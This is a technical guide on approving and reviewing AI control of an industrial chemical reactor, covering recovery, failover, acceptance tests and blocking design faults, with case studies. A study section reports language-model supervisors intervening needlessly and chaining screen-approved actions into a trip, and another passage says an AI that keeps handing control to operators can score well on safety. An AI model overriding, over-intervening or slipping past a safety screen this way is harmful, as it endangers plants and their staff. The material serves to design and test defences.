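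A quick restart matters more when it is dangerous for equipment to stand still. In a data centre, the servers go on producing heat after a power dip, so the cooling has to restart quickly. But a conventional controller can restart it, so the need for a quick restart is rarely a reason to readmit the AI immediately. Samizo-AITL disqualifies any design with "automatic immediate recovery", which seems too strict for equipment that has to keep running to be safe. Some laws also restrict automatic restarts (see the section on laws).

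### Bringing the reactor back

Suppose the cooling valve stays more than 90 percent open for two minutes on a hot afternoon, and fixed logic cuts the feed. The return to normal operation might take 33 hours.

| Time since the stop | Mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | The feed is shut and the AI disconnected. The stirrer and cooling keep running |
| 40 minutes | Diagnostic | The vessel has settled at 75 °C. Technicians find that the cooling-water temperature sensor reads 4 °C low |
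| 5 hours | Limited, without AI | With a new sensor in place, the feed reopens at half its usual rate and then returns to full. The ordinary controller brings the vessel to 80 °C and holds it there |
| 9 hours | Limited, with AI | The AI may choose setpoints from 78 to 82 °C for 24 hours |
| 33 hours | Normal | The AI gets back its full range of 75 to 85 °C |

Before the AI resumes control, engineers should correct the sensor error in the recorded readings and replay them through the AI. If the requested temperature is now 80 °C, the sensor error explains the fault. If it is still 85 °C, the diagnosis is incomplete and the AI should not resume control.

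The narrow range leaves a little more time in an emergency. The worst-case rise to 120 °C takes 6 minutes and 20 seconds from 82 °C, 30 seconds longer than from 85 °C. The 24-hour trial covers one daily cycle of the cooling water's temperature. But if the water was at 27 °C when the reactor stopped and reaches only 22 °C the next day, the trial hasn't repeated the conditions that caused the trouble. The engineers should extend the trial until the water reaches 27 °C again, or keep a lower setpoint limit for when the water is warm.

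Even a well-chosen day is weak evidence about rare faults. An AI that caused ten demands a year on the stop function, ten times as many as the reliability calculation assumes, would cause none in a random 24-hour period about 97 percent of the time. The trial can catch a gross error, such as a sensor wired the wrong way round, but the evidence for a low demand rate has to come from the tests in the next section.

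### Wind-up and bumpless transfer

The handover to the ordinary controller at five hours can cause a new stop if the designer has overlooked the controller's memory of past errors. Suppose that the controller calculates the cooling valve's opening, in percent, as

5 × error + accumulated term.

The error is the vessel temperature minus the setpoint. The accumulated term changes by one percentage point a minute for each degree of error. In steady production at 80 °C, the error is zero, the accumulated term is 50 and the valve is half open.

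During the stop, other logic holds the valve 20 percent open and the vessel stays at 75 °C. The ordinary controller cannot move the valve, but it keeps calculating with a setpoint of 80 °C. Its error is −5 °C, so the accumulated term falls by five points a minute. After 40 minutes it has dropped from 50 to −150. Engineers call this integrator wind-up.

The usual remedy is bumpless transfer. Just before the handover, the controller takes the measured temperature as its setpoint and sets the accumulated term so that its output matches the valve's actual position.

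| At the handover | Wind-up ignored | Bumpless transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Valve position before | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Setpoint | 80 °C | 75 °C |
| 5 × error | −25 | 0 |
| Accumulated term | −150 | 20 |
| Calculated opening | −175, so the valve shuts | 20 percent |

With wind-up, the valve jumps from 20 percent open to shut. Suppose that, with the feed open again and no cooling, the vessel warms by 1.5 °C a minute. The valve stays shut after the vessel passes 80 °C because the controller first has to work off its accumulated error. It begins to open about 14 minutes after the handover, at roughly 96 °C, which is 4 °C below the trip point. This warming does not trigger the rate-of-rise limit, which is set at 2 °C a minute. If wind-up had lasted five hours, the valve would still be shut when the vessel reached the trip point.

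With bumpless transfer, the valve doesn't move at the handover. The setpoint then climbs from 75 to 80 °C at 0.5 °C a minute, which takes ten minutes. The controller should also stop accumulating error whenever the valve is fully open or fully shut, because the same problem arises then. The reviewer can check all this by asking for recordings of valve position and temperature during handovers in both directions, including one after a stop of several hours.

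A learned model can have a similar problem if it uses a history of recent readings, because that history may still include readings from the stop when the model returns to service. The designer can let the model run with its output disconnected until the history contains only readings from normal operation, and check the output during that time.

### Failover in data-centre cooling

Google has used AI to control cooling in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends back actions, which a local control system checks before carrying out. An earlier version from 2016 only recommended actions, and operators found that carrying them out took too much effort.

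Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for Google's AI control system, four of which concern leaving AI control. The system switches to a neutral state if the AI violates a safety constraint, the transfer is smooth, conventional rules serve as the backup, and operators can take over at any time. Google also gave the AI a narrower operating range than it could have used, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. The average energy saving rose from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent after nine months. Gamble and Gao don't report how many failovers occurred or explain who decides when the AI may resume control. A reviewer given this description by a supplier would have to ask about both.

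Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind then tried a similar method in two commercial buildings with Trane, a maker of building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 percent at a university and 13 percent at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane's control system could switch safely between its usual rules and the AI, and control alternated between them daily. This schedule was meant to compare the two fairly in similar weather, but it also exercised the handover in both directions more often than most plants do.

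The AI in these buildings trained on new data every day, so after a day of conventional control, a different version resumed control. The reactor's approval covers a fixed version, so the recovery procedure has to confirm that the same version resumes control.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI cooling at a working data centre and saved up to 4.09 percent compared with conventional control. Their system tests each control policy on a digital twin, a simulation updated with sensor readings, and an expert verifies the policy. The same check would suit returning an AI to control after a stop, if the simulation is accurate in the plant's unusual state.

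Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that operators increasingly use AI for cooling but that the reported savings are often hard to compare. Despite this growing use, industry surveys cited by Zhang and colleagues show that the share of respondents with confidence in AI-based decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024. Some new systems have no control authority. For example, Salivio's *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (2026) reports that Aligned Data Centers is deploying an AI platform from Phaidra that can read plant data and advise staff but not change anything.

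### Whether operators can run the plant without the AI

A manual override is useful only if operators can run the plant after using it. On the reactor, they need to choose a safe setpoint for the ordinary controller, and to move the cooling valve by hand if that controller has also failed. If the AI at Yokkaichi stops working, operators have no conventional controller and must adjust the column's valves by hand, a job the AI has done for years.

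Operators get too little practice from real failures. If the reactor's AI fails once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew handles a failure about once in five years. The owner therefore has to schedule practice, and the reviewer should test how well the crews handle a failure before approval.

One test is to switch off the AI for a whole shift, with a crew the reviewer chooses. The crew has to keep the vessel between 78 and 82 °C and explain what it would change if the cooling water became warmer. A simulator is better for dangerous situations. The reviewer can simulate a hot afternoon, freeze the AI's setpoint at 85 °C without warning, and time how long the crew takes to notice and respond. With the real reactor, the crew might have less than six minutes. Every crew should pass, since the AI may fail on any shift.

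The reviewer should also watch a crew carry out the written recovery procedure at night with normal staffing. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but one person interviewed for the investigation that Cruise published said staff abandoned it on the night of the crash because it was "too manually intensive". Remote staff had connected to the car while it was still dragging the pedestrian, but the first company-wide message about the dragging came more than six hours later. Koopman recommends regular practice, scripted handovers between teams and a log kept as events happen. The reactor's 33-hour return lasts longer than four eight-hour shifts, so whoever approves the last step may know about the stop only from the log.

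If some crews can't run the reactor without the AI, the owner can still make the reactor safe by stopping production whenever the AI fails. The plant then loses output until the AI is back in use, which increases the pressure to restore it before anyone has found the cause of the failure.

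## Tests to demand and results to accept

The reactor's design rests on several claims that still need evidence: that the trip acts within 60 seconds, that the complete stop function fails on at most 5 demands in 10,000, and that the AI causes no more than one demand a year. For each claim, the reviewer has to decide which tests would support it and what result would be acceptable.

### From simulation to limited authority

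Testing usually starts where a mistake costs nothing and moves towards the real plant.

| Stage | On the reactor | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI runs a model of the reactor through thousands of hot afternoons, pump failures and feed changes | How the AI behaves in situations too rare or dangerous to create on the plant | Effects that the model leaves out |
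| Hardware in the loop | The real controller, trip logic and network receive simulated sensor signals | Delays, overloads and errors where the parts connect | How the real vessel behaves, or a valve coated in deposits |
| Fault injection | Testers freeze sensors, cut cables and send false values | Whether the protection responds to each fault on the list | How often those faults occur, or what happens in a fault nobody listed |
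| Running without authority | The AI reads live data, but its setpoints go only to a log | Whether its requests are sensible when the data is real | How the plant would respond to them |
| Limited authority | The AI may choose setpoints from 78 to 82 °C | How the AI and the plant affect each other | Rare events, and behaviour outside that range |

Simulation results count only if the simulator is accurate. The National Academies describe "sim-to-real shift", a mismatch between simulated training data and the conditions a system meets in use. An AI trained and tested on the same simulator could pass every test by relying on the simulator's errors. The reviewer should ask the supplier to use the simulator to predict a month of plant records that its builders haven't seen. The National Academies also want a separate team to collect the verification data.

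One recommendation is to measure performance in each scenario rather than overall. Suppose the AI controls a simulated reactor for 1,000 days, 20 of them hot, and causes a trip on 10 of the hot days and on no others. Its overall success rate is 99 percent, but its success rate on hot days is 50 percent.

Fault injection should include faults that the supplier says can't matter. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

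When the AI runs without authority, its requests are not carried out, so engineers cannot observe their effects. It may request 84 °C all afternoon while the ordinary controller holds 80 °C, and nobody learns whether 84 °C would have caused a trip. Engineers can replay the requests in the simulator, but that test again depends on the simulator's accuracy. The trial at Yokkaichi partly avoided this problem because operators carried out some of the model's recommendations.

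### Fixing the criteria before the results

An acceptance criterion is a result the system must achieve, or a property it must have, to be approved. Criteria are set before testing because an owner who chooses them afterwards can nearly always find some measure on which the system did well. Engineers who have seen the test cases can also adjust the AI until it passes them, without improving how it handles other cases.

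The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022), a common position of organisations from nine countries, requires the plant owner and the regulator to agree on a safety plan at the start of a project. The plan identifies what evidence the owner will produce, how and when. The task force says its positions also apply to AI.

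A fixed criterion can still be too easy to meet if the owner may repeat the test until the system passes. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, point out that any system put through the same test often enough will pass, even if nobody repairs its faults. The plan should therefore also state what happens after a failure.

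### How many successes are enough

Suppose the reactor's stop function fails on a fraction p of demands, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To show with 95 percent confidence that p is no more than 5 in 1,000, the reviewer wants a test that a stop function at that limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time. So 0.995ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, and

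n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 = 597.7,

which rounds up to 598 tests without a failure. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ p, or 600.

| Highest acceptable failure probability | Successes in a row for 95 percent confidence | For 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 598 | 919 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 5,990 | 9,209 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At ten minutes a test, 598 tests take about 100 hours. The reactor's AI must meet a stricter limit of 5 failures in 10,000, and the 5,990 tests this requires would take about six weeks, running day and night.

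Tests on this scale have been practical for nuclear software. Littlewood and Wright describe the main protection system of a nuclear reactor, which was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The utility company volunteered to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, in addition to the normal licensing process. The University of Bristol reports in *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* that its researchers' methods for such tests are now part of the UK's nuclear power infrastructure.

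A single failure increases the total number of tests needed. Littlewood and Wright show that if the nuclear system had failed on its 1,000th demand, it would have needed another 5,635 successes after the repair, more than the original test required, or 6,634 if it had failed on the first demand. For the reactor's 598 tests, the same method requires about 850 further successes after a failure on test 100, or about 450 after a failure on test 500. The method does not account for a repair that introduces a new fault.

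### When the count is misleading

The formula assumes that the tests resemble real demands. Ladkin and Littlewood require the test inputs to have exactly the same distribution as inputs in the intended use, and they explain why a similar distribution isn't enough. Some programs have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never appeared in the test records but occasionally occurs at the new plant, the program will fail there despite its perfect record.

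Testers must also notice every failure, including a feed valve that closes too slowly.

Repeated testing is a poor guide to the valve's reliability. A valve that has just closed 500 times differs from one that has stood open for six months while deposits built up, and 5,990 closures might wear it out. Engineers therefore calculate the failure probability of valves and sensors from records of similar equipment and the planned interval between tests. Long runs of tests are better suited to the trip's logic, which doesn't wear out in this way.

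The tests may not be independent. Suppose a supplier runs each of 30 situations 20 times with slightly different sensor noise. If all 20 runs of a situation always have the same result, the 600 runs amount to only 30 independent tests. Thirty successes show that the failure probability is below about 1 in 10, whereas 600 independent successes would show that it is below about 1 in 200. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assessors need other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for a record without failures.

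### How long a clean record must be

The AI acts continuously, so its record consists of operating time instead of separate demands. If dangerous outputs occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e to the power −rT. This falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. A clean record of T years therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below

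3 ÷ T.

Three months without a dangerous output show only that the rate is below about 12 a year. Showing that it is below one a year takes 3 years without a dangerous output, and showing that it is below 0.1 a year takes 30. Even if the model at Yokkaichi produced no dangerous output during its 35-day run, that would show only that its rate was below about 31 a year.

Four identical reactors could collect three years of experience in nine months, provided they run the same version of the AI under the same range of conditions. But nine months from autumn to spring would include no hot afternoons. Updating the AI also makes the earlier record weaker as evidence, because the new version didn't produce it (the section on running the review covers retesting).

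A fast simulator might run 30 years of reactor operation over a weekend. If the AI caused 50 trips in that run, the reviewer would have good reason to refuse approval. A run without trips is weaker evidence for approval, because the simulator may not reproduce whatever would cause a trip on the plant.

### What reviewers do instead

Because nobody can wait 30 years, reviewers approve designs that would be safe enough even if the AI were much worse than it appears. They start by assuming a high demand rate, as IEC 61511 does when it limits claims for ordinary control systems to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, calls this limit probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard.

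The reactor's layer calculation assumes one demand a year from the AI. Testing can show that this rate is too low, but months of clean operation aren't enough to justify a lower one.

Reviewers also limit the AI's authority so that its worst output can do less harm. A test of the setpoint clamp can cover every kind of value the AI could send, including values it has never sent, so the result doesn't depend on how often the AI makes mistakes.

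The remaining evidence comes from the design. The nuclear task force recommends keeping reliability claims low for complex systems, such as control systems, and relying on simple protection systems for the necessary risk reduction. It wants evidence about the quality of the development process, the product's adequacy and the staff's competence. Even for a single software-based protection system, it treats claims of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands with "extreme caution". For the reactor's trip, the evidence could include the few lines of logic, a proof that the AI can't write to them, and failure records for the sensor and valve.

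### Reasoning models in a simulated chemical plant

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested AI supervision on a much more complicated process than the invented reactor. The supervisors were reasoning models, language models that work through intermediate steps before answering. The plant was a revised version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that control engineers have used as a test case since the 1990s. It links a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper (a column that purifies the product). Because some material flows back to the reactor, a disturbance in one vessel can affect another hours later.

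Ordinary control loops moved the valves throughout, and the model couldn't command a valve directly. The model received a summary of the plant's state whenever a new alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. Each time, it chose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It could change one of nine setpoints, switch on one of two sets of ready-made control loops, start one of four approved procedures, do nothing or shut down the plant.

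A two-stage screen checked the model's proposals. The first stage applied fixed limits on the range and size of a change, the time between changes and the total number of actions. For changes to setpoints and control loops, the second stage simulated the next six hours with and without the change. It blocked a change that would cause a trip, bring one forward by more than six minutes, or further reduce an already narrow margin to the pressure or temperature limit. Liquid levels had no minimum margin, so a change's effect on them was grounds for blocking it only if the simulation predicted a trip. After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal once.

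Alhazmi designed 13 scenarios. In five, the plant would settle without help, so the right decision was to do nothing. In another five, basic control always ended in a trip that full conventional control could prevent. The last three required a change in product grade that basic control couldn't follow. Each scenario ran with three patterns of sensor noise, for a total of 39 runs per configuration.

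The study compared four model configurations with three alternatives: basic control with the advanced loops switched off, full conventional control with them all on, and a scripted supervisor that applied nine fixed alarm rules. The supervisor had the same information, actions and screen as the models. The main model, Anthropic's Sonnet-5, ran at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Configuration | Episodes without a trip, of 39 | Needless interventions, of 15 | Correct diagnosis reached and kept, of 39 | Average product (m³) |
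|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Scripted supervisor | 39 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 22 | 999 |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 24 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 10 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 15 | 1,058 |

Full conventional control and nine fixed rules prevented every trip. The models prevented nearly every trip, which looks impressive only if they are compared with basic control alone. They were much better than the rules at identifying causes, but the plant made 6 to 12 percent less product under the models than under full conventional control, which engineers had tuned for this plant.

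In 40 of 60 episodes, the models also intervened when they should have left the plant alone. They had been told to show restraint, and they had a perfect six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. Most of these interventions caused no trip, but in one episode GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault in a plant that would have settled by itself and took five actions in under six hours. Together, the actions set off a slow swing in the vessel levels, which drained the stripper and tripped the plant about seven hours after the last action.

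The other two trips also came from the stripper's level. Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a feed imbalance for a sticking valve and switched on the right control loops too late. GLM-5.2 replaced a correct diagnosis with a false one, a loss of feed. In all three episodes, every action the plant carried out had passed the screen, which examined one action at a time over six hours. It couldn't detect a series of acceptable actions that added up to a trip much later.

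### Testing the screen itself

Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes for Sonnet-5 at high effort, first without the six-hour simulation check and then without any screen. The plant completed all 39 episodes both times. Removing the screen changed almost nothing because, in the original run, the simulation check had blocked none of the model's 468 decisions and the fixed limits had rejected only three, for slightly oversized steps. The result therefore doesn't show that a screen is unnecessary.

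The study provides little evidence on whether the screen would stop a dangerous action. The simulation check blocked only two proposals in the whole study, both from Sonnet-5 at low effort, in an episode that still ended in a trip. To test the reactor's filter, the reviewer should bypass the AI and send known dangerous commands to the filter, including sequences in which each command looks harmless on its own.

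The screen and the models also used the same simulator. It started from the plant's exact state and included the actual disturbance. This information isn't available on a real plant, so the results are a best case for prediction. On a real plant, an error in a shared simulator could make the model and the screen wrong at the same time.

### Why avoiding trips is a poor criterion

If "no trips in 39 episodes" had been the only criterion, the main model would have passed despite intervening needlessly in 9 of 15 episodes. The absence of trips is also weak statistical evidence. Even if the 39 episodes were independent random samples, they would show only that the chance of a trip is below about 7 percent. But they were 13 scenarios, each run three times, so the true figure could be as high as 21 percent.

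Alhazmi showed the problem more clearly in a larger comparison without the reasoning models, running 64 further scenarios three times each. The scripted supervisor avoided a trip in 191 of 192 episodes, compared with 189 for full conventional control. But the supervisor averaged about 39 time steps per episode outside the plant's limits, compared with about 3 for conventional control. It also intervened in 78 of the 135 episodes that needed no help.

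Trip counts can also hide wrong diagnoses. Alhazmi trained a simple fault classifier that correctly identified only about half of 16 test cases. Acting on its answers still avoided every trip because one general-purpose response worked for many different faults, but that response might not work for the next fault.

A reviewer should measure needless interventions, time spent outside limits, the stability of diagnoses, and production. The results should compare the AI with the best conventional controller available, because beating a deliberately weakened one doesn't justify giving the AI authority.

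The test has to use the same inputs as the installed system. In an early version of the study, the summary listed the required product grade but not how far the product was from it. In one scenario, Sonnet-5 took no action, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the deviation to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points with the same model and instructions.

Fixed logic could block interventions whenever the plant would stay within its limits without them. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, a cautious version of this logic cut the share of time the system ran without handing over to an operator from 100 to 41 percent. The reviewer should ask for that share along with the safety score, because an AI that keeps handing over to an operator can score very well on safety.

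### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published the criteria it uses to approve its system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria. According to *Safe to Deploy* (Waymo, 2025), the company applies them before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles.

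| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether the hazard analyses are complete and the resulting safety requirements are in place |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit known weaknesses, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that haven't |
| Collision avoidance | How the car compares with a reference driver when other road users cause a conflict |
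| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores on traffic-rule tests, and expected rates of violations or compliance |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
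| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every relevant bug, judged by its worst plausible effect |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed and resolved remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring in service can find new risks and suspend operations |

The criteria cover both the car's performance and whether people have finished their safety work. Impeded progress is the closest equivalent to the reactor's needless stops. A car that stopped whenever it was uncertain might rarely hit anything, but it would block traffic and could cause other collisions.

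Waymo chooses the reference driver it uses as a benchmark. One that it uses internally is unimpaired and always has eyes on the conflict, which makes it a stricter benchmark than an average driver.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. The people responsible for each method propose them, a steering committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a safety board approves them. After the tests, the people responsible for each method report the results, the committee recommends a decision, and the board makes it. The board also decides how to deploy the new version, and can limit the total mileage, divide that mileage among cities and introduce the version to part of the fleet first. For the reactor, this would mean approving the AI for 78 to 82 °C first and widening the range later.

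Favarò and colleagues published no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell whether a given release met them. No criterion automatically outranks the others, so the board forms an overall judgement, although single events have blocked deployments. This flexibility may suit a system with many different risks, but it partly undoes the benefit of fixing targets in advance, since the board can still decide how much a missed target matters. Waymo (2026) still referred readers to a paper for its acceptance criteria in September 2026, when its cars had driven 270 million autonomous miles.

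### Acceptance criteria for the reactor

The reactor is simple enough for a stricter rule. It must pass every test in the table, so good production can't make up for a slow feed valve.

| Measure | Threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's error in vessel temperature | At most 1 °C for 95 percent of the time, and never above 3 °C | Predict 30 days of plant records that its builders haven't seen, including a hot week |
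| Setpoints that reach the controller | Always from 75 to 85 °C, below the cap for the valve's position, and changing by at most 0.5 °C a minute | Send 10,000 requests through the installed logic, including 200 °C, old values and NaN |
| Response time of the stop | At most 60 seconds every time | Heat the temperature sensor past 100 °C and time the feed valve as it closes against normal feed pressure, 20 times |
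| Failure probability of the stop | At most 5 in 10,000 for the whole function, by calculation, and no failures in 598 tests of the logic | Check the calculation against equipment records, then stage 598 different demands chosen at random from those expected in service |
| AI's effect on the stop | No delay and no cancellation | Repeat 50 of those demands while the AI's login sends every message it is permitted to send |
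| Demands on the trip | At most 20 in 30 simulated years | Run the AI with recorded weather and feed data, and with equipment faults at realistic rates |
| Response to faults | Peak temperature of at most 115 °C, and removal of the AI within 30 seconds if its signal is lost | Inject every cause in the hazard study, alone and in pairs, with real hardware and a simulated vessel |
| Needless interventions | Setpoint moves of more than 1 °C in at most 5 of 100 cases, and no trips | Simulate 100 disturbances that would settle without help |
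| Time above 90 °C | No more than with the ordinary controller at a fixed 80 °C | Run both through the same 30 simulated years |
| Benefit | At least 2 percent more product, or 2 percent less cooling water for the same product | Use the same comparison |
| Requests made without authority | None that leads to a trip | Record three months of requests, including the hottest weeks, and replay them in the simulator |
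| Operation with limited authority | No demand on the trip caused by the AI | Run for three months at 78 to 82 °C |
| Operation without the AI | Every crew keeps the vessel between 78 and 82 °C | Switch off the AI for one full shift per crew |

Some of these thresholds, such as the 60 seconds and the 5 in 10,000, follow from earlier calculations. Others, such as the 2 percent benefit, are judgements that the owner and reviewer should agree on before the first test. The list includes the benefit because an AI that achieves nothing does not justify extra demands on the trip.

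The limit of 20 simulated demands in 30 years allows for random variation. Twenty demands average 0.67 a year, but the true rate could be nearly 1. With 21, the reviewer could no longer be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below the rate of one a year assumed in the layer calculation.

The 598 tests of the logic only support a claim that its failure probability is at most 5 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit for the whole stop function. The rest of the case has to come from the simplicity of the logic and from the calculation for the sensors and valve. Similarly, the owner can't justify a less reliable stop function by pointing to three months in which the AI ran with limited authority and had no problems.

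## Design faults that should block approval

Reviewers must refuse approval to any design with a blocking fault, however good its other results are. For example, an AI that helps control a reactor could pass every simulation and still have a login that lets it change the settings of the reactor's trip, the automatic emergency shutdown. Reviewers can find most of these faults before the long tests begin.

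| Blocking fault | How it shows on the reactor |
|---|---|
| Learning can change a limit | In the code, the 85 °C maximum is a variable that the learning program can write |
| The stop is only a warning | In a test, the reading passes 100 °C and a message appears, but the feed valve stays open |
| Production restarts by itself after a stop | In a test, the feed reopens as soon as the vessel cools below 100 °C |
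| Two protections share a part | On the drawings, both lead back to one sensor, model, power supply or valve |
| The AI or an outsider can alter the protection | The network drawing shows a path from the AI's computer to the trip, and in a test the AI's login can change a trip setting |
| Records are missing or editable | After a test stop, the log has no entry, or an operator's account can delete it |
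| The AI's authority grew after the hazard analysis | The setpoint range in the installed code is wider than the range in the hazard study |
| A person is the safeguard but can't act in time | The hazard study lists "operator responds", but crews in a drill need longer than the process allows |

GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook chapter, introduces a much longer checklist but warns that using one will not in itself make systems safer. So the reviewer should ask for the drawing, the line of code or the test recording rather than accept a supplier's ticked box. Earlier sections cover limits, stops and recovery, including why some engineers defend learned limits and how a Cruise car kept driving with a pedestrian beneath it.

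### When good performance can't compensate

The reviewer can grade a fault by asking whether good performance elsewhere could compensate for it. Suppose the AI was tested only with cooling water up to 25 °C. The reviewer can approve the design on the condition that fixed logic hands control to the ordinary controller whenever the water is warmer, so that the AI runs only at temperatures where it performed well in tests.

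The reviewer should refuse approval if the safety trip reads the same temperature sensor as the AI. When that sensor fails, both will be wrong, however well the AI was trained. A year of smooth production wouldn't change this, because it would show only that the sensor hasn't failed yet.

Uber's test cars had driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian there in March 2018, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report. The design had no way to predict that someone might cross away from a crosswalk, and driving the route repeatedly did not correct that fault.

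Another independent protection can compensate for a design fault, but good performance can't. If the reactor's relief device were reliable enough to meet the company's target alone, a faulty trip would matter much less. But with one demand a year and a relief device that fails one time in 100, the vessel would burst about once a century, which is 2,000 times the target rate.

A fault's grade doesn't depend on how easy it is to repair. An engineer can remove the AI's access to the safety trip in minutes, but the reviewer should still refuse approval until someone has removed it and tested the result. Any conditions of approval have to protect the plant from the first day. A promise to fit a second sensor within six months doesn't do this, because the plant would run with the fault until then.

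The engineer's checklist from Samizo-AITL uses similar grades, "Go", "Conditional Go" and "No-Go", and gives no weight to claims about performance. It disqualifies a design for only four faults: learned envelopes, immediate automatic recovery, stops that only warn, and no log of boundary violations. It doesn't include shared sensors or reliance on people who lack time to act, though both contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

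### Protections that share a part

Suppose the owner builds the reactor's stop function from two complete trips, each with its own sensor, logic and valve, and each failing on 1 demand in 100. If their failures were independent, both trips would fail together on 1 demand in 10,000, like the paired sensors in the section on stopping. That is within the limit of 5 in 10,000.

But the same feed passes through both valves and may clog both with the same deposits. Let p be the probability that one trip fails, and β the share of its failures that also defeat the other. The probability that both fail is then

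βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If a tenth of failures are shared, the pair's failure probability is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 1,000. The pair is about ten times more likely to fail than it appeared, and shared causes account for more than 90 percent of its failures.

| Share of failures in common | Both trips fail, per 10,000 demands | Within the limit of 5? |
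|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Yes |
| 1 percent | 2.0 | Yes |
| 4 percent | 4.9 | Yes |
| 10 percent | 10.8 | No |
| 20 percent | 20.6 | No |
| All | 100 | No |

A third trip of the same kind would barely help. If the shared tenth of failures disables all three, they would still fail together on 10.0 demands in 10,000, compared with 10.8 for two. The owner would do better to remove shared causes than to add more trips.

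The one-tenth share is an assumption, and one plant will never see enough double failures to measure it. The designer therefore has to argue from the equipment's design that the share is below about 4 percent. HSE recommends protections that use different technology and independent utilities, have separate maintenance and test procedures, and are physically separated. On the reactor, one trip could measure temperature and close the feed valve, while the other measures pressure and stops the feed pump. Different technicians could test them on different days.

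To check the claim, the reviewer lists everything each protection needs between the vessel and the valve, including power, compressed air, network switches and software. Testers then switch off each item that appears on both lists and check what still works. The electricity supply deserves particular attention. If one supply feeds the cooling pump, the stirrer and the emergency cooling, a single failure makes the reactor overheat and removes part of its protection. Multiplying the two frequencies as though the failures were unrelated would then greatly underestimate how often they happen together.

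Drawings rarely show when two components rely on the same model. If the reactor's AI and its predictive filter use the same model of the reaction, the reviewer shouldn't count the filter as protection against errors in that model, though it can still catch other mistakes by the AI.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case of reliance on a single sensor. Its MCAS function, conventional software with no learned components, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Before the first crash, a repair had left the sensor miscalibrated, and nobody had noticed. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's summary of its review, lists activation by wrong data from a single sensor as the first of seven safety issues.

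*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes a December 2015 email in which a Boeing employee asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. Six months later, a colleague answered a similar question by saying MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty, but it didn't shut down in either accident. A reviewer who gets an answer like this should ask for a recording of a test in which the system receives a false signal.

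MCAS now uses both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors. Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the designer has to decide what the system does then. An aircraft can fly without MCAS, so MCAS can stay off. If the sensors in the reactor's trip disagree, the trip should normally stop the feed.

### Routes into the protection system

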